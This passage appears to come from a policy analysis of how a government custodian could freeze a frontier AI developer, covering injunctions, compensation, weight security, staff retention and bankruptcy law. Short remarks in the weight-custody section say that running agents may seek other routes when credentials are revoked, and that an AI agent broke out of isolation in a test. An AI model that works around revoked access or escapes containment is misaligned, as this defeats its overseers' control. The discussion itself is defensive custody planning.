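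The ruling would help less with a full freeze, because Alito assumed that the conservator was trying to rehabilitate the company. If a conservator switched off the example firm's models with no plan to switch them back on, the firm's owners could make Brown's argument with much stronger facts. If a court agreed, it would find that the conservator had exceeded its powers, and the bar would no longer apply. A receiver that locked the models away indefinitely would have a similar problem, because a receiver's job is to liquidate the company.

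The result would be different if the law combined the bar on court orders restraining the custodian with a mandate to hold and secure the models. The custodian would then have the power to keep the models out of use, and no judge could stop it from doing so. If it started training a model or gave a copy to an intelligence agency, it would exceed its powers and the owners could seek an injunction. They would first have to find out, so the law would also need to let an outsider inspect the custodian's records.

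### What the government might owe afterwards

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The owners can sue for it in the Court of Federal Claims even when injunctions are barred. They are entitled to compensation only if the government acted within its authority.

*United States v. Pewee Coal* is the best precedent for a temporary takeover. In 1943, the government took possession of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike and held the Pewee company's mine for about five months. The managers stayed on as government agents and had to fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!" The company later sued for its operating losses.

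In 1951, the Supreme Court upheld an award of $2,241.26 against the government. Four justices reasoned that a government that runs a business is entitled to the profits and must bear the losses. Justice Stanley Reed, who provided the fifth vote, would not have made the government pay every loss, but he agreed to this award because it covered a wage increase the government had imposed.

The outcome was different when the government closed mines without taking possession of them. During the Second World War, it ordered gold mines to shut down so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the order was not a taking, so the owners received no compensation. A stop order against the example firm might therefore cost the government much less than custody, even if the firm lost just as much.

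Bank owners usually fail to get compensation. In *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court held that owners who enter a heavily regulated industry must expect the government to take over a failing bank. In 2022, the same court rejected takings claims over the profit sweep. AI investors could reply that when they invested, no law allowed anyone to take over a developer. That reply would be weaker from people who invested after Congress passed such a law.

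The shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did better with the contract claims that *Perry Capital* had left open. The mutual-fund manager Fairholme Funds and other shareholders argued that FHFA had broken an implied promise to deal with them fairly. The first jury could not agree, but in August 2023 a second jury awarded $612.4 million, based on the fall in the share prices when the amendment became public. With interest, the judgment came to about $812 million, and FHFA appealed. The cost fell on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, not the Treasury. The verdict came 11 years after the amendment and left it in place.

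For the example firm, the amount would depend mainly on what a court counted as loss. Suppose the custodian imposed a full freeze for 180 days:

| What the court counts | Rough amount |
|---|---|
| Lost profit | Almost nothing, since the firm spends all its revenue |
| Operating losses, if every bill continues | $14.8 billion |
| Operating losses, if the custodian ends the computing contracts on the first day | $3 billion, plus damages owed to suppliers |
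| Customers who never return | $60 billion, if the firm was worth $300 billion and lost a fifth of its value |

The $300 billion valuation is an assumption. *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) provides some support for the last row. The Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and the Supreme Court held that compensation had to include the value of the customers the laundry lost because it could not serve them during that time. An AI company may lose customers in the same way if its model falls behind competitors during a freeze.

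The government would argue that a dangerous model was worth much less than investors believed. It generally owes no compensation for forbidding a use of property that existing law already prohibited, such as a nuisance that endangers neighbors. To rely on that rule, it would have to prove the danger in court, possibly years later and with evidence it wanted to keep secret. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by setting a compensation formula in advance, such as the firm's unavoidable bills plus a fixed sum for lost business.

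### Anthropic's suits show what happens without a bar

None of these statutes protects the Pentagon from injunctions, so Anthropic could seek one in March 2026. During a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, which shut its models out of defense work. The government did not take over the company, but the cases give a good idea of how judges would react if it tried.

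The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. One went to Judge Rita Lin in California, who issued a preliminary injunction 17 days later. She delayed it for a week so that the government could appeal (Gold and Cole, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's effort to 'punish' Anthropic*). The other went directly to the D.C. Circuit, which refused to suspend the second designation. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military technology during a conflict (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

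The final rulings also differed:

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic such a risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Was the motive retaliation for its speech? | Yes | No, it had refused a contract term |
| Did it need notice beforehand? | Yes, without real urgency | No, prompt notice afterwards was enough |
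| Result | Designation canceled | Designation upheld |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives Lin's reasons. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it had no access to the model after delivery. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she made the injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay.

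The D.C. Circuit reached a different conclusion on much the same facts. The government had dropped the claim about altering a delivered model, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In a dissent quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

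Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. It objected that the majority had excused missing procedural steps because following them would not have changed the Pentagon's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The second designation remained in force.

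An AI custodian without a bar would face the same uncertainty. One judge might return the weights after 17 days, and another might leave the custodian in place for the 200 days that the D.C. Circuit took to decide. Part of Lin's ruling could help a custodian, though. She accepted that the government may act before giving notice if a terrorist group might otherwise move its money. A government with evidence that managers might copy the weights could make the same argument.

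### The case for fast relief

Anthropic's experience is a good argument for letting judges intervene quickly. Three days before the first designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to accept his contract terms or face punishment. If Congress had given him the power to take custody of the company and barred courts from issuing injunctions against it, he could have threatened to replace the managers instead. Anthropic could still have brought its free-speech claim, but the custodian would have controlled its money, staff and records during the case. Compensation years later would not have brought back researchers who had joined competitors.

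A court case also makes the government explain its actions. Lin found the weaknesses in the Pentagon's memorandum because the government had to file the documents behind its decision. At a hearing in July, she said these documents had made the record worse for the government, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

Defenders of the bar on injunctions can reply that a judge's mistake may be impossible to correct. If somebody copies the weights while an injunction is in force, reversing it on appeal will not recover them. Judges would also have to assess technical evidence within days, and a company with good lawyers would ask for an injunction whether or not the takeover was justified. With banks, because delay could harm many more people, Congress accepted that some owners would suffer wrongly.

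But the bank rule works partly because a failing bank's owners often have little left to lose. The example firm's owners could lose tens of billions of dollars. The government is also more likely to want an AI developer's products for itself than a failed bank's mortgages.

A law could separate control of the company from access to the weights. From the first day, a judge could bar the custodian from running, copying or transferring a model. The judge could also order the custodian to pay for the company's lawyers. The government would have to prove its case at a hearing within 14 days. If it failed, the managers would get the rest of the company back at once, but the weights would stay locked for up to ten more days while an appeals court reviewed the decision.

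Under a full freeze, those 24 days would cost the example firm about $2 billion in revenue. The law should make the Treasury pay if the government loses. Otherwise, an administration could seriously damage a company by bringing a case it expected to lose.

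## Securing model weights and keys

A judge can order that a model stay locked up during an appeal, but the order achieves little unless the custodian has already found and secured every copy. Two failed cryptocurrency exchanges, FTX and Mt. Gox, give some idea of how hard this is, because much of what they held for customers also existed only as data. Anyone who has a coin's private key, a long secret number, can send the coin to someone else. Exchanges keep the keys they need for daily trading in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet, and careful exchanges keep the rest offline in "cold" wallets.

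### The night FTX filed for bankruptcy

At about 4:30 a.m. on November 11, 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried gave up control of FTX to John Ray, who had previously managed the remains of Enron. Ray first put the company into bankruptcy. Six days later, Ray reported in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022) that Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang had controlled access to the main businesses' coins, and that an unsecured group email account gave access to private keys for FTX companies around the world.

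FTX's new managers took nearly five months to publish a first report on these failures, according to Kitco News' *FTX's first interim report since bankruptcy reveals massive failures* (2023). TechTarget's *FTX bankruptcy filing highlights security failures* reports that FTX kept almost all its coins in hot wallets and stored the keys to billions of dollars' worth in Amazon's cloud. More than a dozen people could reach the central wallets, though few of them needed to. The Block reported that some keys were unlabeled and that staff could have copied others without anyone noticing.

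That Friday night, someone began moving coins out of FTX's wallets. The company learned of this only when a restructuring adviser alerted employees, CryptoGlobe (2023) reported. Ray's team hurried to move the remaining coins to new cold wallets. By November 17 they had secured about $740 million and counted at least $372 million in unauthorized transfers. The later report put the theft at about $432 million.

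Some outsiders who saw the transfers hoped that the bankruptcy administrators were moving the coins to safety, while others suspected that insiders were stealing them, according to Fortune (2022). Roberts (2024) reported that an FBI affidavit and security experts eventually attributed the theft to outside criminals who specialized in hijacking cell phones. An AI custodian might face the same confusion, since copying weights to a vault looks much like stealing them. Cloud providers would need a list of the custodian's own transfers to block any others.

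Ray also controlled data that he left unopened. Unknown people had tried to break into the stores that held it, and his advisers warned that opening them could expose the data to theft. Without it, he could not list the company's 50 largest creditors, including customers. This would be less of a problem for a custodian who only had to hold a model, because the custodian would not need to open the file.

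FTX's own freeze on customer withdrawals also had a gap, because on November 10 the exchange made an exception for users in the Bahamas. Customers elsewhere then bought digital collectibles from Bahamian users at inflated prices, and the sellers withdrew the proceeds, according to the *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024). A development freeze makes a much larger exception for released models, so the custodian should expect people to try to pass off forbidden work as customer service.

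### The rival claim from the Bahamas

The Securities Commission of the Bahamas froze the assets of FTX's Bahamian subsidiary the day before the American filing. On November 12, after hearing only the commission's side, the Bahamian Supreme Court authorized the transfer to the commission of all the coins on the FTX.com exchange that the subsidiary held or controlled.

Ray's team accused the commission of breaking the automatic stay, the rule that stops others from taking a bankrupt company's property. The team also claimed to have "credible evidence" against the Bahamian government, according to ION Analytics' *New FTX CEO alleges ‘complete failure of corporate controls’*. The Bahamian liquidators asked the Delaware court to make Ray's team hand over electronic records. The two sides settled this by agreeing to cooperate, but the Bahamian liquidation continued. Cambridge (2025) was still reporting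 to the court there three years later, in *Twenty Eighth Affidavit of Kevin Cambridge*.

By January 2023, two months after filing for bankruptcy, FTX had traced $1.6 billion of digital assets to FTX.com. Ray's team, the American custodian, held less than half of this, about $742 million, in cold storage. The Bahamian commission held $426 million, and thieves had taken $323 million, according to Cryptonewz (2023).

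Some of FTX's coins were in accounts at other exchanges. Cleary found that thirteen of these exchanges asked for legal papers before giving Ray's team access, and that twelve then cooperated. The thirteenth, Gate.io, froze the accounts but later stopped cooperating. FTX's trading arm also listed assets worth $115 million at the exchange KuCoin, which FTX's lawyers judged beyond their control.

By June 2023, FTX had recovered about $7 billion, compared with $8.7 billion of misappropriated customer assets, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Recovers $7 Billion as Unnamed Lawyer Enters Debtors’ Crosshairs*. A custodian can make up for a stolen coin with cash or shares because creditors mainly want to be paid, but nothing else it recovers can make up for the leak of a dangerous model.

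### What Mt. Gox's trustee kept for a decade

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, collapsed in February 2014. It said it had lost about 850,000 bitcoins, 100,000 of them its own. In March it found about 200,000 in a wallet it no longer used. American prosecutors later charged two Russian men with stealing about 647,000 bitcoins from the exchange, starting in 2011, so a custodian appointed after the collapse could not have secured most of the missing coins.

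Between December 2017 and February 2018, the court-appointed trustee, Nobuaki Kobayashi, sold about 36,000 bitcoins and a similar number of coins in an offshoot, Bitcoin Cash, for about $400 million. Under Japanese bankruptcy law, creditors were entitled only to the 2014 price, about $480 a coin, although bitcoin was by then worth many times more. In June 2018, a court moved the case into a different procedure that let creditors share in the gain. Kobayashi began repaying them in coins in July 2024. In October 2025, he postponed the repayment deadline for the third time, to October 31, 2026.

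The long delay was hard on the creditors, but it shows that a custodian can keep valuable data safe for years. Kobayashi still had about 142,000 bitcoins when repayments began, and no theft from his storage had come to light. The old wallet was a welcome surprise for Mt. Gox's creditors, but an AI custodian who overlooked an old copy of the weights would leave a working model outside their control.

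### Why weights are harder to secure than coins

When a custodian moves cryptocurrency to a new key, the old key no longer controls it, so the custodian doesn't have to find everyone who may have copied the old key. Copying model weights to a safe place, however, leaves every other copy usable.

Securing most copies of a model achieves much less than securing most of a firm's cryptocurrency wallets, because a single missed copy contains the whole model. Suppose the example firm has 60 copies of its best model, including backups and copies on researchers' machines, and the custodian has an independent 98% chance of finding each one. If these were 60 equally valuable wallets, the custodian could expect to save 98% of the money. The chance of finding every copy of the model, however, is only about 30%.

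Bitcoin and similar coins also have a public ledger, the blockchain, which records every transfer. Ray hired analysts to search it for coins that FTX had lost track of. Nobody keeps a ledger of the copies of a model. A dispute like the one with the Bahamas would also end differently, because two custodians could each hold a complete copy of the model, and both might keep their copies even after reaching an agreement.

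Securing existing assets does not prevent someone from making new ones. After FTX filed for bankruptcy, someone without authority created about $300 million worth of the exchange's token. Similarly, researchers who kept the training code and data could produce another model while the custodian guarded the old one.

The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because a thief can spend a stolen coin at once but needs expensive computers to run a large model. A forgotten backup is therefore less dangerous than a copy held by a rival developer or a government with computers to spare, though the danger grows as computing gets cheaper.

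### What custody of weights requires

The custodian should stop the agents before changing credentials or encryption keys. Running agents hold passwords and other credentials, and if some of these stop working, an agent may look for another way to finish its task. Changing the encryption key also does not affect a model that is already running, because the key protects the stored file, and the computers have to hold the weights in usable form while the model runs.

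Once the agents have stopped, encryption gives the custodian something close to the coin owner's advantage. If every stored copy is encrypted with the same key, whoever has sole control of the key controls all the copies, including those the custodian hasn't found. This works only if nobody has copied the key or kept an unencrypted file. At FTX, staff could have copied keys without leaving a trace. A developer can make such copying much less likely by keeping its keys in hardware that uses them without revealing them, but it has to do so before the takeover. If the custodian has any doubt, it should encrypt its own copies with a new key and keep looking for old ones, since the old key will still open old backups.

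No one should then be able to use the new key alone. At FTX, a single employee could have moved millions of dollars. FTX also kept no backups of many keys, The Block reported, so losing one could have meant losing the coins for good. A custodian can guard against both dangers by splitting the key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it. If each part has a 5% chance of being stolen, a thief has about one chance in 860 of getting the three parts needed. The risk of losing access is the same if each part has a 5% chance of being lost. These odds assume that the holders fail independently, which is not true of five officials who answer to the same president, so a court and an outside body should hold some of the parts.

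Control of the cloud accounts matters as much as control of the keys, because an administrator can copy files and start computers. Ray had no accurate list of FTX's bank accounts or of the people who could sign for them, so he told every bank he thought might hold FTX's money to freeze withdrawals and ignore instructions from Bankman-Fried. The custodian of an AI project should send a similar notice to every cloud provider the developer is known to have used, including former ones.

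The experience with the thirteen exchanges suggests that the law should give providers two separate duties: to block copying and deletion as soon as they receive notice, and to hand over control when they receive a court order. A provider can freeze an account without deciding who the rightful custodian is. For copies held abroad, the custodian would have to rely on foreign courts and on companies that might behave like Gate.io.

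Logs are often deleted after a set period, so the custodian has to preserve them on the first day. The standard event history in Amazon's cloud, for example, goes back only 90 days unless the customer has arranged to keep more. If a researcher copied the weights four months before the takeover, the record may already be gone. At FTX, Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that deleted messages automatically, and he encouraged employees to use them too. A custodian should suspend all automatic deletion before investigating anything.

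The inventory can then record a hash of each file. A hash is a short number calculated from the file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different hash. The custodian can use it to confirm years later that the sealed file is intact, without running the model. But a search for matching hashes finds only exact duplicates, not copies that someone has retrained or compressed.

### How well developers protect weights now

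A custodian starts with whatever security the developer had. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, sets out five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable governments, and Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could reach it at the time without help from national security agencies. They recommended keeping weights on fewer systems and giving fewer people access, which would also shorten a custodian's search for copies.

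Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security measures, including two-person approval for certain access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit works because the weights are so large. Two terabytes would take about 27 minutes to copy over the fast connection assumed earlier, but more than 18 days at a thousandth of that speed. But the limit can't be too tight, because the model's answers to customers have to leave through the same systems.

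Anthropic designed that standard mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without a government's resources, and left sophisticated insiders out of its scope. This gap matters to a custodian because a takeover could give employees with legitimate access a new reason to copy the weights. AI agents can also break out of isolation, as OpenAI's did during a test in July 2026. A custodian should therefore assume that copies may already have leaked.

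### Sealed storage or deletion

Once the custodian has the known copies, it has to decide whether to keep or delete them. Sealed storage is the obvious choice while the owners can still win in court. If the custodian deleted the weights and then lost the case, the firm would have to train the model again or settle for compensation. Storage is also cheap, since two terabytes fit on a single disk. Most of the cost is for guards and inspections.

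The weights are also evidence that the government and the owners may both need in a dispute over whether the model was dangerous. Judges can penalize a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep. If a copy has already leaked, deleting the custodian's copy could make things worse, because the thief would still have a working model and defenders would have none to test countermeasures on.

The main argument for deleting model weights is that they can be stolen for as long as they are stored. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, the cumulative chance is almost 10% over ten years and about 17% over eighteen, which is how long Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been in conservatorship so far. A future government could also decide to use a stored model. Deletion removes both risks for the copies it reaches, and the custodian can delete encrypted copies quickly by destroying every copy of the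 key. Judges and regulators already accept deletion as a remedy in some cases, such as the FTC's settlement with Everalbum.

Deletion of model weights can't be verified for copies that nobody has found. A company could sign a statement that it has deleted everything, and an inspector could check the systems on the inventory, but neither step would reveal a disk at an employee's home. Deletion therefore works best at a developer that kept few copies and good records, which is also where it is least needed.

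A sensible default would be to keep two sealed copies of the weights in separate places, record their hashes, and delete all other copies once the logs are safe and both sides have confirmed that the sealed copies are complete. Two copies protect against fire or a failed disk, and more would mostly increase the risk of theft. After the appeals are over, a court could order the last two deleted if the government proved that the model was too dangerous to return and that nobody needed it for defense.

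Even then, the halt would not be permanent. The example firm's researchers would remember how they trained the model, and with enough computers and data, they could train a similar one for another employer.

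## Replacing managers and keeping the staff the custodian needs

Researchers may take their knowledge elsewhere, and the custodian needs the employees who know how to keep the company's systems shut down. The custodian therefore has to decide quickly whom to remove, whom to pay to stay and whom to let go.

### How earlier custodians treated managers and staff

In September 2008, FHFA replaced the chief executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac but made few other changes to management. It chose two outsiders from finance, Herb Allison and David Moffett, at much lower pay than their predecessors. Lockhart asked the outgoing chiefs to help with the transition and said that other management changes would be "very limited." Later that month, he told Congress in *The Conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Lockhart, 2008) that FHFA had barred severance pay for the outgoing chiefs and worked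 with their successors on programs to retain employees.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together had about 10,800 employees, according to Mortgage Daily. FHFA kept its own examiners and lawyers on site from the first business day, partly to reassure them that business would continue. A custodian appointed to halt an AI project can't give staff that reassurance.

The FDIC used higher pay to keep staff at Silicon Valley Bank, which had employed 8,528 people at the end of 2022. Late on the Friday that the bank failed, the agency offered them 45 days of work at one and a half times their salary, according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley Bank staff offered 45 days of work* (2023). Bloomberg's *SVB’s New Owner, the FDIC, Gives Workers 45 Days of Employment* (2023) reported that, according to an FDIC spokesperson, asking employees to stay is one of the first things the agency does as receiver.

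The same offer to all 4,000 people at the example firm would cost about $370 million. But someone who earns $500,000 a year would get only about $31,000 more than usual, which is little compared with what AI staff can make from their shares. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of at most $11 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*.

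At FTX, John Ray brought in many outside professionals after Bankman-Fried handed him control. In less than three months, 242 lawyers billed around 35,000 hours, at up to $2,165 an hour, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTX Bankruptcy Advisers' Fees Top $200 Million in Seven Months*. That is about as much work as 75 full-time lawyers would do in the same period.

*FTX’s $950 Million Bankruptcy Fees Among Costliest Since Lehman* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported that the outside firms had collected nearly $948 million by January 2, 2025. The financial adviser Alvarez & Marsal received about $306 million, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell $248.6 million and Ray's consulting firm just over $8 million. Jared Ellias, a Harvard law professor, told Bloomberg that the case would have cost less if FTX had kept proper records. Still, most customers were due to get back 118% of what FTX owed them.

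Ray could hire accountants and lawyers who had worked on failed companies before. An AI custodian would find few outsiders who knew how a leading developer's systems worked, and many of them would work for the developer's competitors. FHFA's approach is therefore a better starting point for the example firm. The custodian could replace the chief executive and the head of research, and keep the heads of security and infrastructure unless it had reason to distrust them.

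### Retention pay in bankruptcy

Keeping those two department heads would be harder in a bankruptcy. Since 2005, 11 U.S.C. 503(c) has restricted retention payments to a bankrupt company's insiders, including its officers. Cooley's *Section 503(c) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2007) explains that the court can approve such a payment only if it finds that the person has a genuine offer from another business at the same or higher pay, and that their services are "essential to the survival of the business."

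The law also caps the payment at ten times the average of similar payments to non-management employees that year. If there were no such payments, the cap is 25% of any similar payment to the same insider the year before.

The mortgage lender Fieldstone tried to pay seven department heads bonuses of two months' salary. One ran its computing systems and firewalls and another protected its data, so these two resembled the people an AI custodian would most want to keep. The bankruptcy judge first allowed the bonuses, but a higher court ruled that all seven were officers because the board had appointed them. When the case came back, Schneider (2010), in *In re Fieldstone Mortgage Co*, refused the payments. Officers needed a job offer from another business to qualify, and the only offer came from the company buying Fieldstone, which didn't count.

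In a full freeze, the requirement that an insider be essential to the business's survival may be the greater obstacle. A security chief who keeps every model switched off does little to help the business survive, even though she may be essential to public safety.

Companies have avoided the restrictions by paying executives retention bonuses before filing for bankruptcy. GAO's *Enhanced Authority Could Strengthen Oversight of Executive Bonuses* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, examined about 7,300 companies that filed in fiscal year 2020. None asked a court to approve retention bonuses for executives, but 42 had paid them before filing, sometimes only two days before. A custodian who takes over by surprise can't arrange bonuses in advance.

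The restrictions are looser for ordinary employees and for bonuses tied to results. GAO found that 70 companies asked to pay bonuses during bankruptcy and that courts approved nearly all the requests. A bankruptcy trustee could therefore pay engineers who are not officers to stay, and could try to reward the security chief for a complete inventory of the weights. Section 503(c) applies only in bankruptcy, so a new custody law could let the custodian pay whatever it needed.

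### How many people a freeze needs

Running the example firm takes most of its 4,000 staff. In a full freeze, the custodian mainly needs the staff who handle security, infrastructure and incident response, because nobody has to train models, sell them or support customers.

A rough estimate of the staff needed starts with an assumed number of posts that somebody must fill day and night. One employee covers about 34 of the 168 hours in a week, after allowing for holidays, illness and training, so each post needs five people.

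| Work in a full freeze | Posts filled day and night | People |
|---|---|---|
| Watching accounts, storage and computing at three cloud providers | 9 | 45 |
| Responding to incidents | 6 | 30 |
| Maintaining the systems that keep everything locked | 5 | 25 |
| Guarding two sealed copies of the weights | 4 | 20 |
| Searching for missing copies and examining logs | Office hours | 60 |
| Tracing what the paused agents had changed | Office hours | 30 |
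| Law, finance, personnel and customer notices | Office hours | 40 |
| Total | 24 | 250 |

That is about 6% of the firm's staff. At one and a half times their salary, they would cost about $190 million a year.

The estimate could easily be wrong. If the round-the-clock work needed twice as many posts, the total would rise to 370. It could also fall well below 100 once the custodian had finished its search and deleted the surplus copies.

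A development freeze would need far more people because the released models would stay in service. If serving customers took a third of the firm's staff, the custodian would need about 1,300 people in addition to the 250, plus specialists to check that nobody was training a new model.

A headcount also doesn't measure what each person knows. If only one engineer understands how the firm's software restarts failed jobs, 250 others may not be enough without that engineer. A full freeze would also take away the AI agents that the engineers rely on. The custodian could use a competitor's model instead, but that would send the competitor details of the firm's security.

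Some staff would refuse to stay. If six in ten accepted, the custodian would have to identify and make offers to about 420 people to fill 250 jobs.

### The OpenAI staff revolt

OpenAI's staff quickly turned against new management after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023. The board relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026).

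By the next morning, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had set up a subsidiary for Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday it promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that about 500 employees signed the first version of a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, and that the number passed 700 by Monday afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 had signed by the end of Monday.

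Sutskever signed too. He testified in 2026 that he had changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday, publicly sided with the staff, and the board replaced her on Sunday. The board reinstated Altman five days after firing him.

Microsoft could have given the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave much of what they needed to continue their work, because it had an exclusive license to use and sell OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers. One co-founder estimated that buying out the employees' shares would have cost about $25 billion (Gulf News, 2026, *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*). Helen Toner, then a director, testified that Microsoft's offer had made the threat to leave much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends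 Partnership with OpenAI*).

But the signatures probably overstate how many employees would have left. A former employee later called the threat a bluff, and others said they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*, which relayed a Business Insider report. Employees also had money at stake, because the firing put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. The episode is good evidence that staff can organize within a weekend, but it doesn't show whether a project would survive the move, since Altman's return made the move unnecessary.

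If the same share of the example firm's staff left, about 120 people would remain, less than half the number a full freeze needs. But the threat to leave would give the staff less leverage than it did at OpenAI, where the board wanted the company to survive. The main danger is that staff could join a partner that has computers and a license to the firm's technology, as Microsoft did. The custodian should find out before the takeover whether any partner holds such a license, and the law should suspend any such license.

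### What the law can do about people who leave

The government can't make the staff stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and courts don't order people to perform employment contracts, though they may award damages for breaking one. Most American employees have no fixed term and may resign at any time.

In California, where many AI developers are based, the custodian generally can't stop former employees from joining a competitor either. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids most non-compete agreements, and since 2024 the state has applied this rule to agreements signed elsewhere. An exception for owners who sell their business lasts only while the buyer carries on a similar business, which a custodian enforcing a full freeze would not be doing.

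Trade-secret law gives the custodian more options. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue someone who takes or discloses its secrets, and a custodian with the directors' powers could do so on the company's behalf. A judge can order the return of files and forbid the use of particular methods. But the judge can't stop someone from taking a new job merely because of what they know, and employees may use their general skills anywhere. It would also be hard to prove that a researcher had reused a training method from memory.

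The custodian could pay important researchers to remain employees without doing any work. Employees generally may not also work for a competitor. Keeping 300 researchers on these terms for 180 days would cost about $74 million, though any of them could still resign.

Congress could make it illegal to train certain models without permission. Such a law would give a court receiver grounds to suspend training, and it would work better than restrictions on individual researchers because it would also bind their next employer. Researchers could change jobs freely but could not restart the project at a new employer without permission. The law would not reach a laboratory abroad. Export controls can restrict the sharing of some technical knowledge with foreigners, but they are hard to enforce against what a person remembers.

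### Relying on people who want the project restarted

The employees the custodian most needs may also gain the most if the freeze fails. Their shares would probably rise if development resumed, and many would believe the government had made a mistake. An engineer could leave a copy of the weights off the inventory, describe an upgrade as a repair, or claim that a paused agent was essential. At the mortgage companies, by contrast, FHFA and the employees both wanted the business to continue.

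Some employees may support the halt, especially if they had raised concerns. But Sutskever's reversal suggests that the custodian shouldn't count on them to hold out against nearly all their colleagues.

The custodian could reduce the financial conflict by buying the retained employees' shares at a fixed price. If the 250 people held $5 million each, this would cost $1.25 billion, which may be worthwhile if a leak would defeat the purpose of the freeze. It would be cheaper to hold back part of their pay until an outside inspection confirmed that no model had run and no copy was missing. Neither method would change the mind of someone who opposed the freeze on principle.

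The custodian also needs its own experts who can tell when an insider's explanation is wrong. Before the 2008 takeover, FHFA borrowed senior mortgage-credit specialists from the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency to check its analysis. An AI custodian could borrow security specialists from other agencies, as long as they took orders only from the custodian and could not take anything back to their agencies. Insiders could explain the systems while these outsiders held the administrator accounts and made the changes.

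Outside professionals have a conflict too, because firms that charge by the hour earn more the longer a freeze lasts. In the FTX case, a court-appointed lawyer, Katherine Stadler, reviewed the bills. An appeals court also required an independent examiner to investigate the company, overruling a trial judge who had confidence in Ray, as Fortune (2024) reported. An AI custody law could require both kinds of review from the start and have the reviewers report to the court rather than to the custodian, who may also have reasons to prolong the freeze.

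## The duty to creditors and the cost of a stopped company

The 250 people needed for a full freeze would cost the example firm about $190 million a year, but the firm also owes $2 billion a month for computing. A freeze could therefore bankrupt a company that was solvent the day before. A bankruptcy trustee would then work for the creditors, who want to be paid and may not care whether the models stay off.

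### What a bankruptcy trustee must do

In a liquidation, 11 U.S.C. 704 requires the trustee to "collect and reduce to money the property of the estate" and to close the case quickly. The business normally stops, but section 721 lets the court authorize the trustee to run it for a limited period if this benefits the estate and fits an orderly liquidation. A trustee might ask to keep a model in service for a few months, because buyers would pay more for a model that still had customers.

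In a reorganization, section 1106 requires the trustee to investigate the company, including whether its business is worth continuing, and to file a plan for paying the creditors or explain why there isn't one. It does not require the trustee to turn everything into money. Section 1108 lets the trustee run the business unless the court orders otherwise. Everyday sales need no permission, but section 363 requires the trustee to give creditors notice and a chance to object before a sale outside the ordinary course of business, such as a sale of the model weights. Judges usually approve such a sale if the trustee has a sound business reason.

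In both kinds of case, the trustee has a duty to maximize the value of the estate, as the Supreme Court put it in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985). That duty doesn't require the trustee to continue work that loses money. The example firm spends $1 billion a month on computing for training that may not pay off for a year or more, so a liquidating trustee would probably stop training just to save cash. But the trustee would then sell the half-trained model and the training code to someone who could finish the training.

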